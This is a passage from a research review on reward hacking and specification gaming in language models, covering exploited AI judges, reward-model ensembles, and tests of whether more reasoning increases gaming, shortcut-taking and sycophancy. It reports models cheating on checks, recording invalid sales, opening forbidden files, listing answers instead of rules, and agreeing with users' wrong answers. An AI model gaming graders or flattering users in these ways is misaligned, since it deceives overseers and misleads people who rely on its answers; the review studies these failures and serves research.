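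The same behaviour also misled a judge that was not used in training. In the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy scored 89.6%, slightly ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include software engineering and maths. But a second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts by similar means.

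These policies would look fine by the usual measure, the gap between proxy and gold scores. The gap was small because both the proxy and the gold judge scored them highly, even though their answers were useless to the person asking.

### More reasoning, and whose reasoning

Liu and colleagues then varied the judges to see what had kept the gold scores high. In one test, they trained three 8-billion-parameter judges to imitate the gold judge's reasoning at low, medium and high effort. The judges' own reasoning averaged about 43, 200 and 982 tokens, respectively. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic, multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

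| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Outcome for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, imitates low-effort reasoning | 79.9 | Worst exploitation of the three effort levels |
| 8B, imitates medium-effort reasoning | 86.0 | Higher gold scores than with low effort |
| 8B, imitates high-effort reasoning | 89.3 | High gold scores |
| 4B, imitates high-effort reasoning | 85.9 | High gold scores |
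| 4B, reasons, but never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Exploitation, low gold scores |
| 8B, reasons, but never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Exploitation, low gold scores |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Exploitation, low gold scores |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Exploitation, low gold scores |

Results were clearly better, as measured by the gold judge, when the judge reasoned more. The policies also took longer to earn high rewards from the medium-effort judge than from the low-effort one. But a judge that learned to reason only through reinforcement learning, without examples from the gold judge, did not provide this benefit, and neither did rubrics, the lists of criteria that the gold judge wrote for each prompt.

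Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising a judge's reasoning, and not just its verdicts, can be critical. A less encouraging explanation for high gold scores is that the two judges make the same mistakes. A judge that has learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning has probably learned its mistakes too, so an exploit that works on the imitator also works on the gold judge. A judge trained only on scores makes different mistakes, so the exploits that work on it fail on the gold judge.

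Raychev and colleagues' experiment with creative writing fits this explanation. Their judge also reasoned, but gold ratings from a separate model did fall late in training. Shared blind spots can't fully explain the result, though, because the Llama policy's answers also misled GPT-4.1, whose reasoning nobody had copied. Some weaknesses may be common to many language models. Human ratings of checkpoints from before the steep climb would help show whether the reasoning judges had produced real improvements before the policy found its exploit.

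### Strong exploits from policies that do not think

A policy evidently does not need to reason to find a strong exploit. Llama-3.1-8B wrote no reasoning trace, yet it learned by trial and error to mislead a much larger judge that reasoned at length about each answer. It wrote at least 1,024 answers per step, so it had made more than 700,000 attempts by step 700.

The experiment can't show whether thinking would have helped the policies find the exploit sooner, because none of them used thinking. The starting model does seem to matter. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did much worse on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the difference in starting model.

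One way a starting model could matter is through the answers it already tends to give. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on maths problems, using AI judges that compared its answers with a reference solution. Such judges sometimes accept worthless replies, such as a lone bracket. For 14 kinds of worthless reply, the researchers measured how often the starting policy wrote it ($\hat p$) and how often the judge accepted it (the false-positive rate, FPR). With 256 answers per training step, the expected number of rewarded replies of that kind is

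$$256\cdot \hat p\cdot \mathrm{FPR},$$

which they call its exposure.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of their 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind of reply to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, but in only 6 was it also the one the judge accepted most readily. The time it took to take hold was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. These replies were very rare in the original policy (19 out of 174,760 answers), so the researchers had to plant them in an earlier round of training. Three control runs without planting showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

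On this account, thinking should speed up exploitation only if it makes the policy produce overrated answers more often. The experiment with the word "absolutely" doesn't fit, because the thinking copy picked up the word sooner even though it used it less at the start. Thinking may have done something besides change the starting frequency, but each copy was run only once, so the difference could be luck.

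Lyu and colleagues also found that exploits took hold only on hard problems. They ran 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the difficulty of the problems. In seven pairs, exploitation occurred with the hard problems and not with the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The reason is that GRPO scores answers relative to one another. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share $q$, an accepted answer gets an advantage (the weight of its update) of

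$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

A worthless reply has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, but about 0.5 if the judge also accepts five good answers.

If thinking helps a policy solve more of the problems, worthless replies would therefore have less of an advantage. This is the best experimental support so far for the idea that thinking improves answers and so slows exploitation. However, it applies mainly to judges that pass or fail an answer, because a graded score can still reward style when every answer is good.

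### Why test scores are a poor guide

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set predicted training outcomes poorly. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement of any judge in the table, but the policies trained with it still collapsed. Two 4-billion-parameter judges differed in agreement by less than a point, yet training with them led to opposite outcomes. Because the gold judge was itself misled, these outcomes are an imperfect measure of which judge was more robust.

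*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) found a similar mismatch using outside benchmarks. It compared two reasoning judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracy on three standard tests differed by at most 0.6 points, and used each to train a copy of Qwen3-8B. Reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on benchmarks of maths, science, coding, instruction following and chat, while the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

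The judges' reasons for their verdicts may explain the difference. If a user's presentation went badly, a judge might correctly prefer the more sympathetic reply, but only because it uses bullet points. A policy trained against that judge could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. Gemini 3 Pro compared the judges' reasons with reference explanations, and on one test it found that 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's were based on the wrong reasons.

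Across the judges that Lai and colleagues tried, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the performance of the policies trained with them. The correlation rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when a verdict counted as correct only if the reason was also right. However, the comparison seems to include only about seven judges, and the one collapsed policy could account for much of the contrast. In a more direct test, they trained 14-billion-parameter judges in two ways. Policies averaged 59.4 across the benchmarks with a judge rewarded for correct verdicts alone, and 61.7 with one that also had to give the right reason.

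The policy in these runs was probably a thinking one, since the length penalty excluded text in the reasoning trace and the starting model already solved 77.6% of the problems from a difficult maths competition. So a thinking policy can apparently exploit one reasoning judge severely but improve when trained with another of almost equal accuracy. Lai and colleagues didn't train a non-thinking policy for comparison.

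Lyu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against choosing a judge by its accuracy. Fine-tuning raised one judge's accuracy on the policy's own answers from 93.3% to 97.9%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs but the original in only one. Fine-tuning had improved the judge on ordinary answers but made it more likely to accept certain worthless ones.

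Part of the problem is that the answers a reward model grades change as the policy trains. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks usually contain answers from other models, but in training a reward model grades only what the current policy writes. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces one such benchmark, reports that its scores predict performance well in best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, it describes high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient. This difference makes sense because best-of-n sampling doesn't change what the policy writes.

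Large differences in accuracy do matter, so a fixed test can rule out a bad grader, though it is little help in choosing between two good ones. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical training with gpt-oss-120b in place of GPT-4o-mini as the grader. On a fixed test, gpt-oss-120b matched a panel of three stronger models on 92% of criteria, while GPT-4o-mini matched it on 83%. The share of new credit that was incorrect stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120b, but had climbed to 65% with GPT-4o-mini. Liu and colleagues' three effort levels also line up with agreement.

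Even an accurate grader is limited by the criteria it applies. When Mahmoud and colleagues showed the panel the rubrics, it preferred the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the starting model on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Because the policy had exploited a weakness in the criteria, a grader that applied them perfectly would still have rewarded it.

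### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using Gao and colleagues' design. They trained five proxy reward models that differed only in random seed, and optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy that answers directly.

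Averaging the five scores is the simplest method, but one reward model that badly overrates an answer can still pull up the average. The researchers therefore also tried using the lowest of the five scores, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

$$R=\text{mean of the scores}-\lambda\cdot\text{variance of the scores}.$$

With best-of-n sampling, neither of these methods showed overoptimization up to n = 12,500, even when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. The ensembles improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% over single reward models, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With reinforcement learning, the two methods reduced overoptimization on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty (0.01). A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent it, which noticeably lowered the gold reward.

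Later results have been less encouraging. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles work better when their members differ in pretraining and not just in fine-tuning. Even these ensembles did not eliminate exploitation, because all their members shared some errors.

Afrin and Shihab give a formula for how much shared errors matter. If $J$ judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging them reduces error only as much as averaging

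$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are worth 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under 2. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives the corresponding result for training. If the reward models have no bias in common, the gold reward of a policy trained on an ensemble of $n$ of them approaches the best achievable at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. If they do share a bias, adding more of them doesn't remove it.

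*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on grade-school maths problems, using the combined score of several language-model evaluators as the reward. Training was smoother than with one evaluator, but eventually the share of correct answers fell while the reward kept rising. The policy had settled on patterns of bad reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted. The policy wrote out its reasoning, but the evaluators apparently read it, so the experiment doesn't test a policy whose reasoning trace goes unscored.

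The ensemble experiments from 2023 predate today's reasoning models, and ensembles might work less well against thinking policies. The errors a policy can find by reasoning about graders are probably the ones that several reward models share, while ensembles are better at cancelling the arbitrary quirks of individual models. Testing this would require training matched thinking and non-thinking policies, once against a single reward model and once against an ensemble.

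### Updating the reward model during training

Another approach is to keep updating the reward model as the policy changes. Collecting new human comparisons and retraining the whole model at every step would be far too expensive. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a less expensive method, R2M, in which the reward model also receives the policy's hidden states, the internal activations the policy uses to predict each word.

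A small added component combines these hidden states with the reward model's own representation of the answer, and relies on them more as training goes on. After each policy update, the method trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring answers to each prompt over the lowest-scoring ones. An extra loss term spreads out scores that have become too similar. Only the added component and the final scoring layer change, so the method needs little extra compute.

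Huang and colleagues used the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO to compare R2M with a fixed reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, R2M raised the win rate from 26.0% to 31.2% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 30.2% to 38.2% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarising Reddit posts, it raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy.

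These are solid gains, but they probably don't come from resisting exploitation. The reward model's own scores decide which answer in each new training pair counts as better, so the pairs add no new human judgments. If the model already scores an exploit highest, the update pushes it to favor that exploit more strongly. The researchers also didn't track a separate gold reward through training, so a late decline like the ones Liu and colleagues saw could have gone unnoticed.

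None of the three policies wrote a reasoning trace. A thinking policy's hidden states would carry information about the trace as well as the answer. That might help the reward model detect an exploit the policy had planned, but it would also let the trace influence the score, and training could then shape the trace to raise the score.

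## Finished models tested at different amounts of thinking

Researchers can also vary a finished reasoning model's thinking budget and measure how often it exploits a flawed criterion. This takes much less compute than training matched policies, but it can't show whether thinking helps a policy learn a reward model's errors. Most of these tests, except those of sycophancy, use a criterion stated in the prompt or a programmed check rather than a learned reward model.

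Some of the results could still carry over. The tests can show whether thinking makes a model more or less likely to act on a habit of exploitation, and whether it helps the model satisfy a grader without doing the task. They tell us much less about a reward model's unstated preferences, which a model can't read in its prompt.

### Gaming a stated criterion

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users would not want. In a data-entry task, the model has to summarise three articles, but one of the files is empty. The checking script, which the model can read, only tests for three summaries of 200 to 500 characters, so an invented summary passes. In a sales task, the model is $45,000 short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and has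 one valid sale, worth about $30,000. It can reach the quota only by recording an invalid sale, such as one that belongs to a colleague.

Two more settings use easy and hard coding problems in which one unit test requires a wrong output. Two others use multiple-choice questions in which a wrong answer or a harmful action gets a high score. In another, an email assistant decides whether its user sees a message recommending a rival assistant. The last is a customer-service task.

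The researchers compared low and high effort in six models. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort meant 2,480 tokens of reasoning and high effort meant 16,000. For the others, they used the developer's own settings. All six models gamed the criterion more often at high effort. If effort made no difference, all six would show an increase about one time in 64, although models from the same developer aren't really independent. The effect was weak, and the error bars overlapped for three of the six models. It was strongest for OpenAI's models.

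The results were also mixed across settings. Every model had at least one setting in which more thinking reduced gaming. In the sales task, the Claude models cheated less with more thinking, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated more.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had expected that thinking could either reduce exploitation, by giving a model that exploits a criterion on impulse a chance to reconsider, or increase it, by helping the model work out what will score well. The results for the two Claude models suggest both effects. Their rates of gaming were highest or joint highest with reasoning switched off, lowest with a little reasoning, and higher again with a lot.

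However, switching off reasoning removed only the separate reasoning trace. The coding prompts still told the model to think before submitting code, and the email prompt told it to reason out loud, so these tests partly compared two ways of reasoning.

A model can also reason that it shouldn't cheat and then cheat anyway. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of cheating by AI agents, describes a case in which Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After seven failed designs, it reasoned that using a colleague's submission would misrepresent what it could do and that it shouldn't look, but it opened the colleague's file in its next step.

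The customer-service task is the closest of the eight to training on human ratings. The model answers questions for a software company, and its instructions are to end every conversation with a link where the customer can rate it. GPT-4.1 plays a friendly customer in some conversations and a belligerent one in others. The model could raise its average rating by leaving out the link when the customer is angry, so the researchers measured gaming as

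$$\max\big(0,\; \text{omission rate with belligerent customers} - \text{omission rate with friendly customers}\big).$$

A model that left out the link in 30% of the angry conversations and 10% of the friendly ones would score 20%.

Reward models also learn from people's judgments, so a model that tries to please raters here might do the same in training. But in this test the model exploits the ratings by choosing who rates it, while a policy training against a reward model can raise its score only by changing its answers. The measure can also overstate the exploitation. A model might leave out the link because asking an angry customer for feedback seemed tactless, not to protect its rating. And because the measure can't go below zero, chance differences between the two rates can only push it up.

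### Listing trains instead of finding a rule

A study of logic puzzles shows a much clearer effect of the thinking budget. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a general rule that picks out the eastbound ones. In a simple example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. But a program that only checks whether the answer labels these trains correctly will also accept "train0 goes east", which isn't a general rule.

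The researchers detect such shortcuts by renaming all the trains and cars and checking the same answer again. If train0 becomes t1, the rule about red cars still picks it out because the car is still red, but the statement about train0 fails because it no longer matches any train. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut. Some shortcuts were disguised. For example, GPT-5 once wrote an answer in the form of a rule whose conditions only listed particular cars by name.

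On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. It wrote about 1,200 tokens per puzzle at low effort and 13,100 at high. It also solved more puzzles honestly as effort increased. The table gives approximate results for the hardest 250 puzzles.

| Effort | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Shortcuts as a share of answers passing the first check |
|---|---|---|---|
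| Low | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | 58 | 18 | 24% |
| High | 110 | 59 | 35% |

GPT-5-mini passed the first check on 149 more of these puzzles at high effort than at low effort. About 40% of that improvement came from shortcuts, but the rest was real, so high effort is still the better choice for a user who can filter out the shortcuts by renaming the trains.

Of the hard puzzles it failed to solve honestly, the model took a shortcut on about 9% at medium effort and 42% at high effort. So shortcuts did not increase merely because the model produced more acceptable answers of every kind.

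GPT-5-mini took this shortcut more often with more thinking, even though listing the eastbound trains takes little thought. One possible explanation is that at low effort, the model submits a wrong rule without noticing. With more thinking, it may test the rule on the trains, find that it fails and fall back on a list that is sure to match. Helff and colleagues could not check this because they had no access to the model's reasoning. If the explanation is right, thinking increased exploitation by making the model better at checking its drafts. Such checking would help less against a learned reward model, whose scores a policy can only estimate.

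Greater ability had the opposite effect from more thinking. The full GPT-5 model took four shortcuts and solved half of the hardest puzzles honestly, while GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three models, took 368 and solved 3%. Thinking and model size can therefore affect exploitation differently, so it is risky to predict the effect of thinking from experiments on model size.

All these results come from one kind of puzzle, and the comparison of effort levels comes from one model. Helff and colleagues leave open whether the pattern extends to other kinds of reasoning, such as mathematics.

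### Reasoning training and the thinking budget

A reasoning model usually differs from an ordinary chat model in its training and in how much it thinks before answering. Changing the effort setting isolates the effect of the amount of thinking. Training seems to matter more, although its effect is harder to isolate.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of open-weight models from before and after reasoning training. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. A 170% increase would raise a 10% rate to 27%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings, which include data entry, and 43% in the others. The 43% figure is probably more relevant to learned reward models, because developers use them mainly for open-ended answers that a program can't check.

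These comparisons don't isolate training, though. In three of the pairs, only the later model writes a reasoning trace, so the difference includes the effect of thinking. The later models are also more capable, and some of the earlier ones had trouble getting far enough in the harder tasks, such as data entry, to have a chance to cheat.

The fourth pair, two versions of OLMo-3-32B, is a cleaner comparison because both versions write reasoning traces. The earlier version learned to write them by imitating other reasoning models. This pair had the smallest increase, 32%. The comparison is still imperfect because the later version's training included DPO as well as reinforcement learning, and the earlier version may have copied some exploitative behavior from the models it imitated.

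*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a much larger difference between two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The tasks involved working with files and tools, and offered shortcuts such as reading the answer from a file meant for the grader. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples after its initial training, took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, did so in 13.9%. Thaman cautions that the models differed in their whole post-training, not only in the use of reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks even though their training also included reinforcement learning, so such training doesn't always lead to high rates.

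The train puzzles are evidence that long reasoning alone doesn't produce exploitation. OLMo-3-32B wrote about 16,000 tokens per puzzle, more than GPT-5-mini at high effort, and took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more reinforcement learning of the same kind, took 13 shortcuts. Three Ministral models, which Helff and colleagues classify as reasoning models trained without RLVR, took none. However, only about half of their answers were in valid logical notation, so they had fewer chances to pass either check.

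Helff and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 thinking model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy was rewarded using the check that shortcuts can pass, and the other using the check with renamed trains. The first copy's scores on both checks rose together until around step 250. After that, its score on the check that shortcuts can pass kept rising while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end, out of a maximum reward of 10. The second copy's gap stayed near zero.

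This shows that a thinking model can learn to exploit a flawed check when trained on it, and that a better check can prevent this. It doesn't show that thinking made the exploitation worse, because both copies thought before answering and there was no non-thinking copy trained on the flawed check to compare them with.

Training and thinking may also interact. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned Llama, Falcon and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The training data mixed ordinary instructions with different proportions of examples whose answers exploit the way they are graded. They also trained classifiers to recognise exploitation from a model's internal activations, using one version of the model fine-tuned only on exploitative examples and another fine-tuned only on ordinary ones.

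Prompting the models to reason before answering raised the exploit-related signal in Llama and Falcon, but raised it less or lowered it in Qwen. The increase was greatest when 5% or 10% of the training examples were exploitative. There was no increase when none of the examples were exploitative. The increase was smaller at 50% and 90% because the signal was already high without reasoning. This pattern is consistent with reasoning amplifying a habit that training has only partly instilled.

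The evidence is fairly weak, however. The classifiers used activations from the reasoning when a model reasoned first, but from the answer when it answered directly, so some of the change may come from the kind of text the model was writing. Wilhelm and colleagues call the evidence correlational, and a stronger internal signal doesn't necessarily mean that the model's answers became more exploitative.

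Researchers could properly separate the effects of training and thinking by testing the same model before and after reasoning training, at several thinking budgets each time. A series of checkpoints from one training run, like the versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied, would be ideal.

### Exploits that take less thought than the task

An exploit may take less reasoning than an honest solution. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to detect exploitation in Qwen2.5 models trained on maths and coding problems with planted loopholes. In one set of maths problems, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. In another, the checking program accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.

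After training, the researchers cut off each reasoning trace at several points and made the model answer immediately. Models that had learned to exploit a loophole could earn the reward after only a small part of their reasoning, while the others needed most of theirs.

The exploiting models didn't necessarily write shorter traces. In the main maths experiment, trace length changed in much the same way during training whether or not the model was learning the exploit. With the loophole for negative numbers, some models wrote an ordinary-looking solution and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. A long trace is therefore poor evidence that an exploit required much thinking.

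In one coding experiment, any program containing the word "else" earned the reward. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to skip its reasoning entirely. Once a policy has learned an exploit this easy, a larger thinking budget should make little difference.

These experiments can't show how common such easy exploits are, because Wang and colleagues chose simple loopholes and trained each model until it earned more reward than an honest model. Learned reward models may also have errors that are harder to exploit, such as giving high scores to carefully constructed but false arguments.

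Models use an exploit less when it takes more work. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had five models play Wordle, a word-guessing game, with the answer in a file that the models could open. At the easiest of six levels of access, the prompt gave the file's location. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and hidden among many folders, with the key stored elsewhere. Each model played 30 games at each level. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi-K2.5 opened the file in every game when the prompt gave its location, and in no games at the other levels. The other three models' cheating declined more gradually as the file became harder to find and read.

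By contrast, most models cheated more when Roth and colleagues made the game itself harder by allowing fewer guesses, or used harder versions of two other puzzles. Thaman also made tasks harder, raising the median number of tool calls in an honest solution from 12 to 23, without changing the available shortcuts. All 13 models exploited the harder tasks more often, and o3's rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%.

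These results suggest that exploitation depends on how difficult the exploit is compared with honest work. Extra thinking can make both easier. Exploitation should fall if thinking helps a model solve a task whose exploit was already obvious, and rise if it helps the model find a hidden exploit in a task that remains too hard. This could explain why extra effort had different effects in different settings, but neither Roth and colleagues nor Thaman varied the thinking budget. GPT-5-mini's results don't fit this explanation neatly, because listing the eastbound trains was easy at every effort level, yet the model did it only at medium and high effort.

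It would help to measure separately whether thinking makes a model more likely to notice an exploit and whether it makes the model more likely to use one it has noticed. Phan and colleagues made this distinction when they compared older and newer models on tasks with planted clues that lead to an answer or other forbidden material. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the clues than three models from 2026, and used fewer of those they found.

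The tests of reasoning effort used models from 2025, so their results may not hold for current ones. Current models also differ greatly in how much they cheat, with overall CheatBench scores ranging from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. More thinking might have little effect on a model that already takes almost every opportunity to cheat, but a large effect on one that often overlooks such opportunities.

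## Sycophancy and persuasion when models think longer

Tests of sycophancy and persuasion reflect a learned reward model's errors better than tests with a stated criterion do, because people often prefer answers that agree with them and sound confident. Reasoning step by step usually makes a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer to a factual question, but it doesn't consistently reduce sycophancy on matters of opinion, where developers rely most on reward models.

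### Why preference data rewards agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced sycophancy to preference data. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of whether people preferred an answer. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. When the researchers optimised answers against a reward model used in training Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

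Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect after training. Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two equally good answers 56% of the time. A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula then gives agreement a bonus of $\log(0.56/0.44)$, or 0.24 points. Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by $e^{0.24/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.05$, that is a factor of about 120, so a policy that agreed half the time before training would then agree more than 99% of the time.

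Agreeing with a user is only a fault if the user is wrong, and a reward model that lacks the relevant facts can't identify those cases. The people who compare responses to provide its training data may miss them too. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

Confident wording can also earn undeserved reward. People who know a subject usually sound surer than people who don't, so a rater who can't check a claim may reasonably treat confidence as a sign that it's correct. A reward model can learn to rely on the same sign, and a policy can then earn reward by sounding confident, whether or not it knows the subject.

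A policy should pick up both habits easily. Most chat models already agree with users and sound confident some of the time, so training can reinforce both from the first step. A thinking policy could also guess that raters like agreement and confidence. The self-praise and closing invitations that became more common in Bhaskar and colleagues' thinking copy may appeal to raters in a similar way, and so may GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025.

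### Agreement with and without step-by-step reasoning

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, gave six models multiple-choice questions. About 3,000 were factual, and about 3,000 were questions with no correct answer, such as whether to report a colleague who uses company resources for a personal project. Each question appeared once on its own, once with the user suggesting an answer, and once with the user attributing the suggestion to a Stanford professor. The researchers prompted the models either to answer immediately or to think step by step first.

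The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if the model switched to the suggested option. That option was never the model's original answer and, on factual questions, never the correct one. The table shows how often models switched from a correct answer to the suggested one, first when answering directly and then with reasoning.

| Model | User's suggestion | Professor's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
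| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% → 17.2% | 16.0% → 25.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% → 14.5% | 50.4% → 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% → 23.9% | 77.3% → 44.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% → 25.1% | 50.7% → 18.4% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% → 1.3% | 21.8% → 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% → 8.2% | 83.9% → 20.7% |

Reasoning made five of the six models less likely to give in to the suggested answer, often by a lot, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave in more. Models that resisted the suggestion didn't always keep their original answer. With reasoning, Llama moved to a third option in 31% to 37% of cases, compared with 4% to 5% without. Feng and colleagues see these shifts as a sign of independent reasoning, but some could be new mistakes.

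The benefit is less consistent on questions with no correct answer. The researchers also counted how often reasoning removed agreement found in the direct answer and how often it added agreement where the direct answer had none. The totals below add up their counts for all six models.

| Questions and source of the suggestion | Reasoning removed agreement | Reasoning introduced agreement |
|---|---|---|
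| Factual, user | 923 | 444 |
| Factual, professor | 1,610 | 347 |
| No correct answer, user | 1,705 | 1,834 |
| No correct answer, professor | 4,229 | 551 |

When a user offered a view on a matter of opinion, reasoning introduced agreement slightly more often than it removed it, but the models differed greatly. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning removed agreement in 7 cases and introduced it in 615, while for o3-mini it removed agreement in 463 cases and introduced it in 63. Being swayed by a user's view of a moral dilemma isn't necessarily a fault. Still, this case most resembles ordinary chat, and the results give little reason to expect that thinking generally protects against sycophancy in chat.

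The kind of pressure matters too. In a smaller test with 100 factual questions, the user doubted the model's first answer and asked if it was sure. Claude's accuracy fell from 88% to 60% when it reasoned, but only from 81% to 75% when it answered directly. GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, losing about 11 points without reasoning and none with it.

One reason for such differences may be that sycophancy is several tendencies rather than one. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. The outputs looked much alike, and a classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time. But from the model's 14th layer onward, the three modes were perfectly separable in its internal activations. Thinking could therefore reduce one mode and leave another unchanged.

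These tests, like others on finished models, measure how inclined a model is to agree, but they don't show whether thinking helped it learn that habit from a reward model. A policy that thought throughout training might have learned to agree much sooner than a non-thinking one, yet still agree less when it thinks at test time.

Feng and colleagues' comparison also doesn't quite test thinking in a separate trace. Five of their models had no such trace, so they wrote their reasoning in the answer itself. The sixth, o3-mini, thinks privately before any answer, so the instruction to reason only added visible steps.

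### Sycophancy behind a plausible justification

When reasoning failed to prevent sycophancy, it often justified the suggested answer. Feng and colleagues examined this in sycophantic answers from Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Three PhD students described the faults in 200 of the answers, and GPT-4o then sorted the rest into the resulting categories.

On factual questions, the most common fault was inconsistency, where the reasoning supported a different answer, or none, but the model still gave the one the user suggested. Made-up facts and calculation errors were less common. In one algebra problem, Qwen reasoned incorrectly and got 2, which was not among the options, then chose the user's suggestion of 12.5.

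A reader who follows the working can catch that mistake, but others are much harder to spot. One question was about how astronomers first measured Pluto's diameter accurately, and the user suggested images from the Hubble Space Telescope. Qwen methodically reviewed all four options and endorsed Hubble. It dismissed the correct answer, brightness measurements during eclipses of Pluto and its moon Charon, on the grounds that eclipses don't directly reveal the diameter. On matters of opinion, the usual fault was listing only the merits of the suggested option.

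This masking could matter in training because the reasoning was part of the answer, so a reward model would score it too. A wrong answer with tidy steps may well score higher than the same wrong answer alone. A thinking policy could likewise draft a justification in its trace and include a polished version in its answer.

When reasoning stopped a model from agreeing with the user's suggestion, the written steps also usually didn't mention the suggestion or give the suggested option extra attention. Yet the researchers' readings of the models' activations indicated that the models had initially leaned towards the suggestion and moved away from it while reasoning. The written steps are therefore an incomplete record of how much the user's opinion influenced the models.

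### Longer traces and resistance to pressure

In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five models that reason about images. The 462 questions covered clock faces, pathology images, mathematical figures and photographs used to test for racial stereotypes. The researchers kept only the questions that each model answered correctly without pressure. They then had a user assert a wrong answer in five ways, from a flat statement to appeals to authority or to what other people think.

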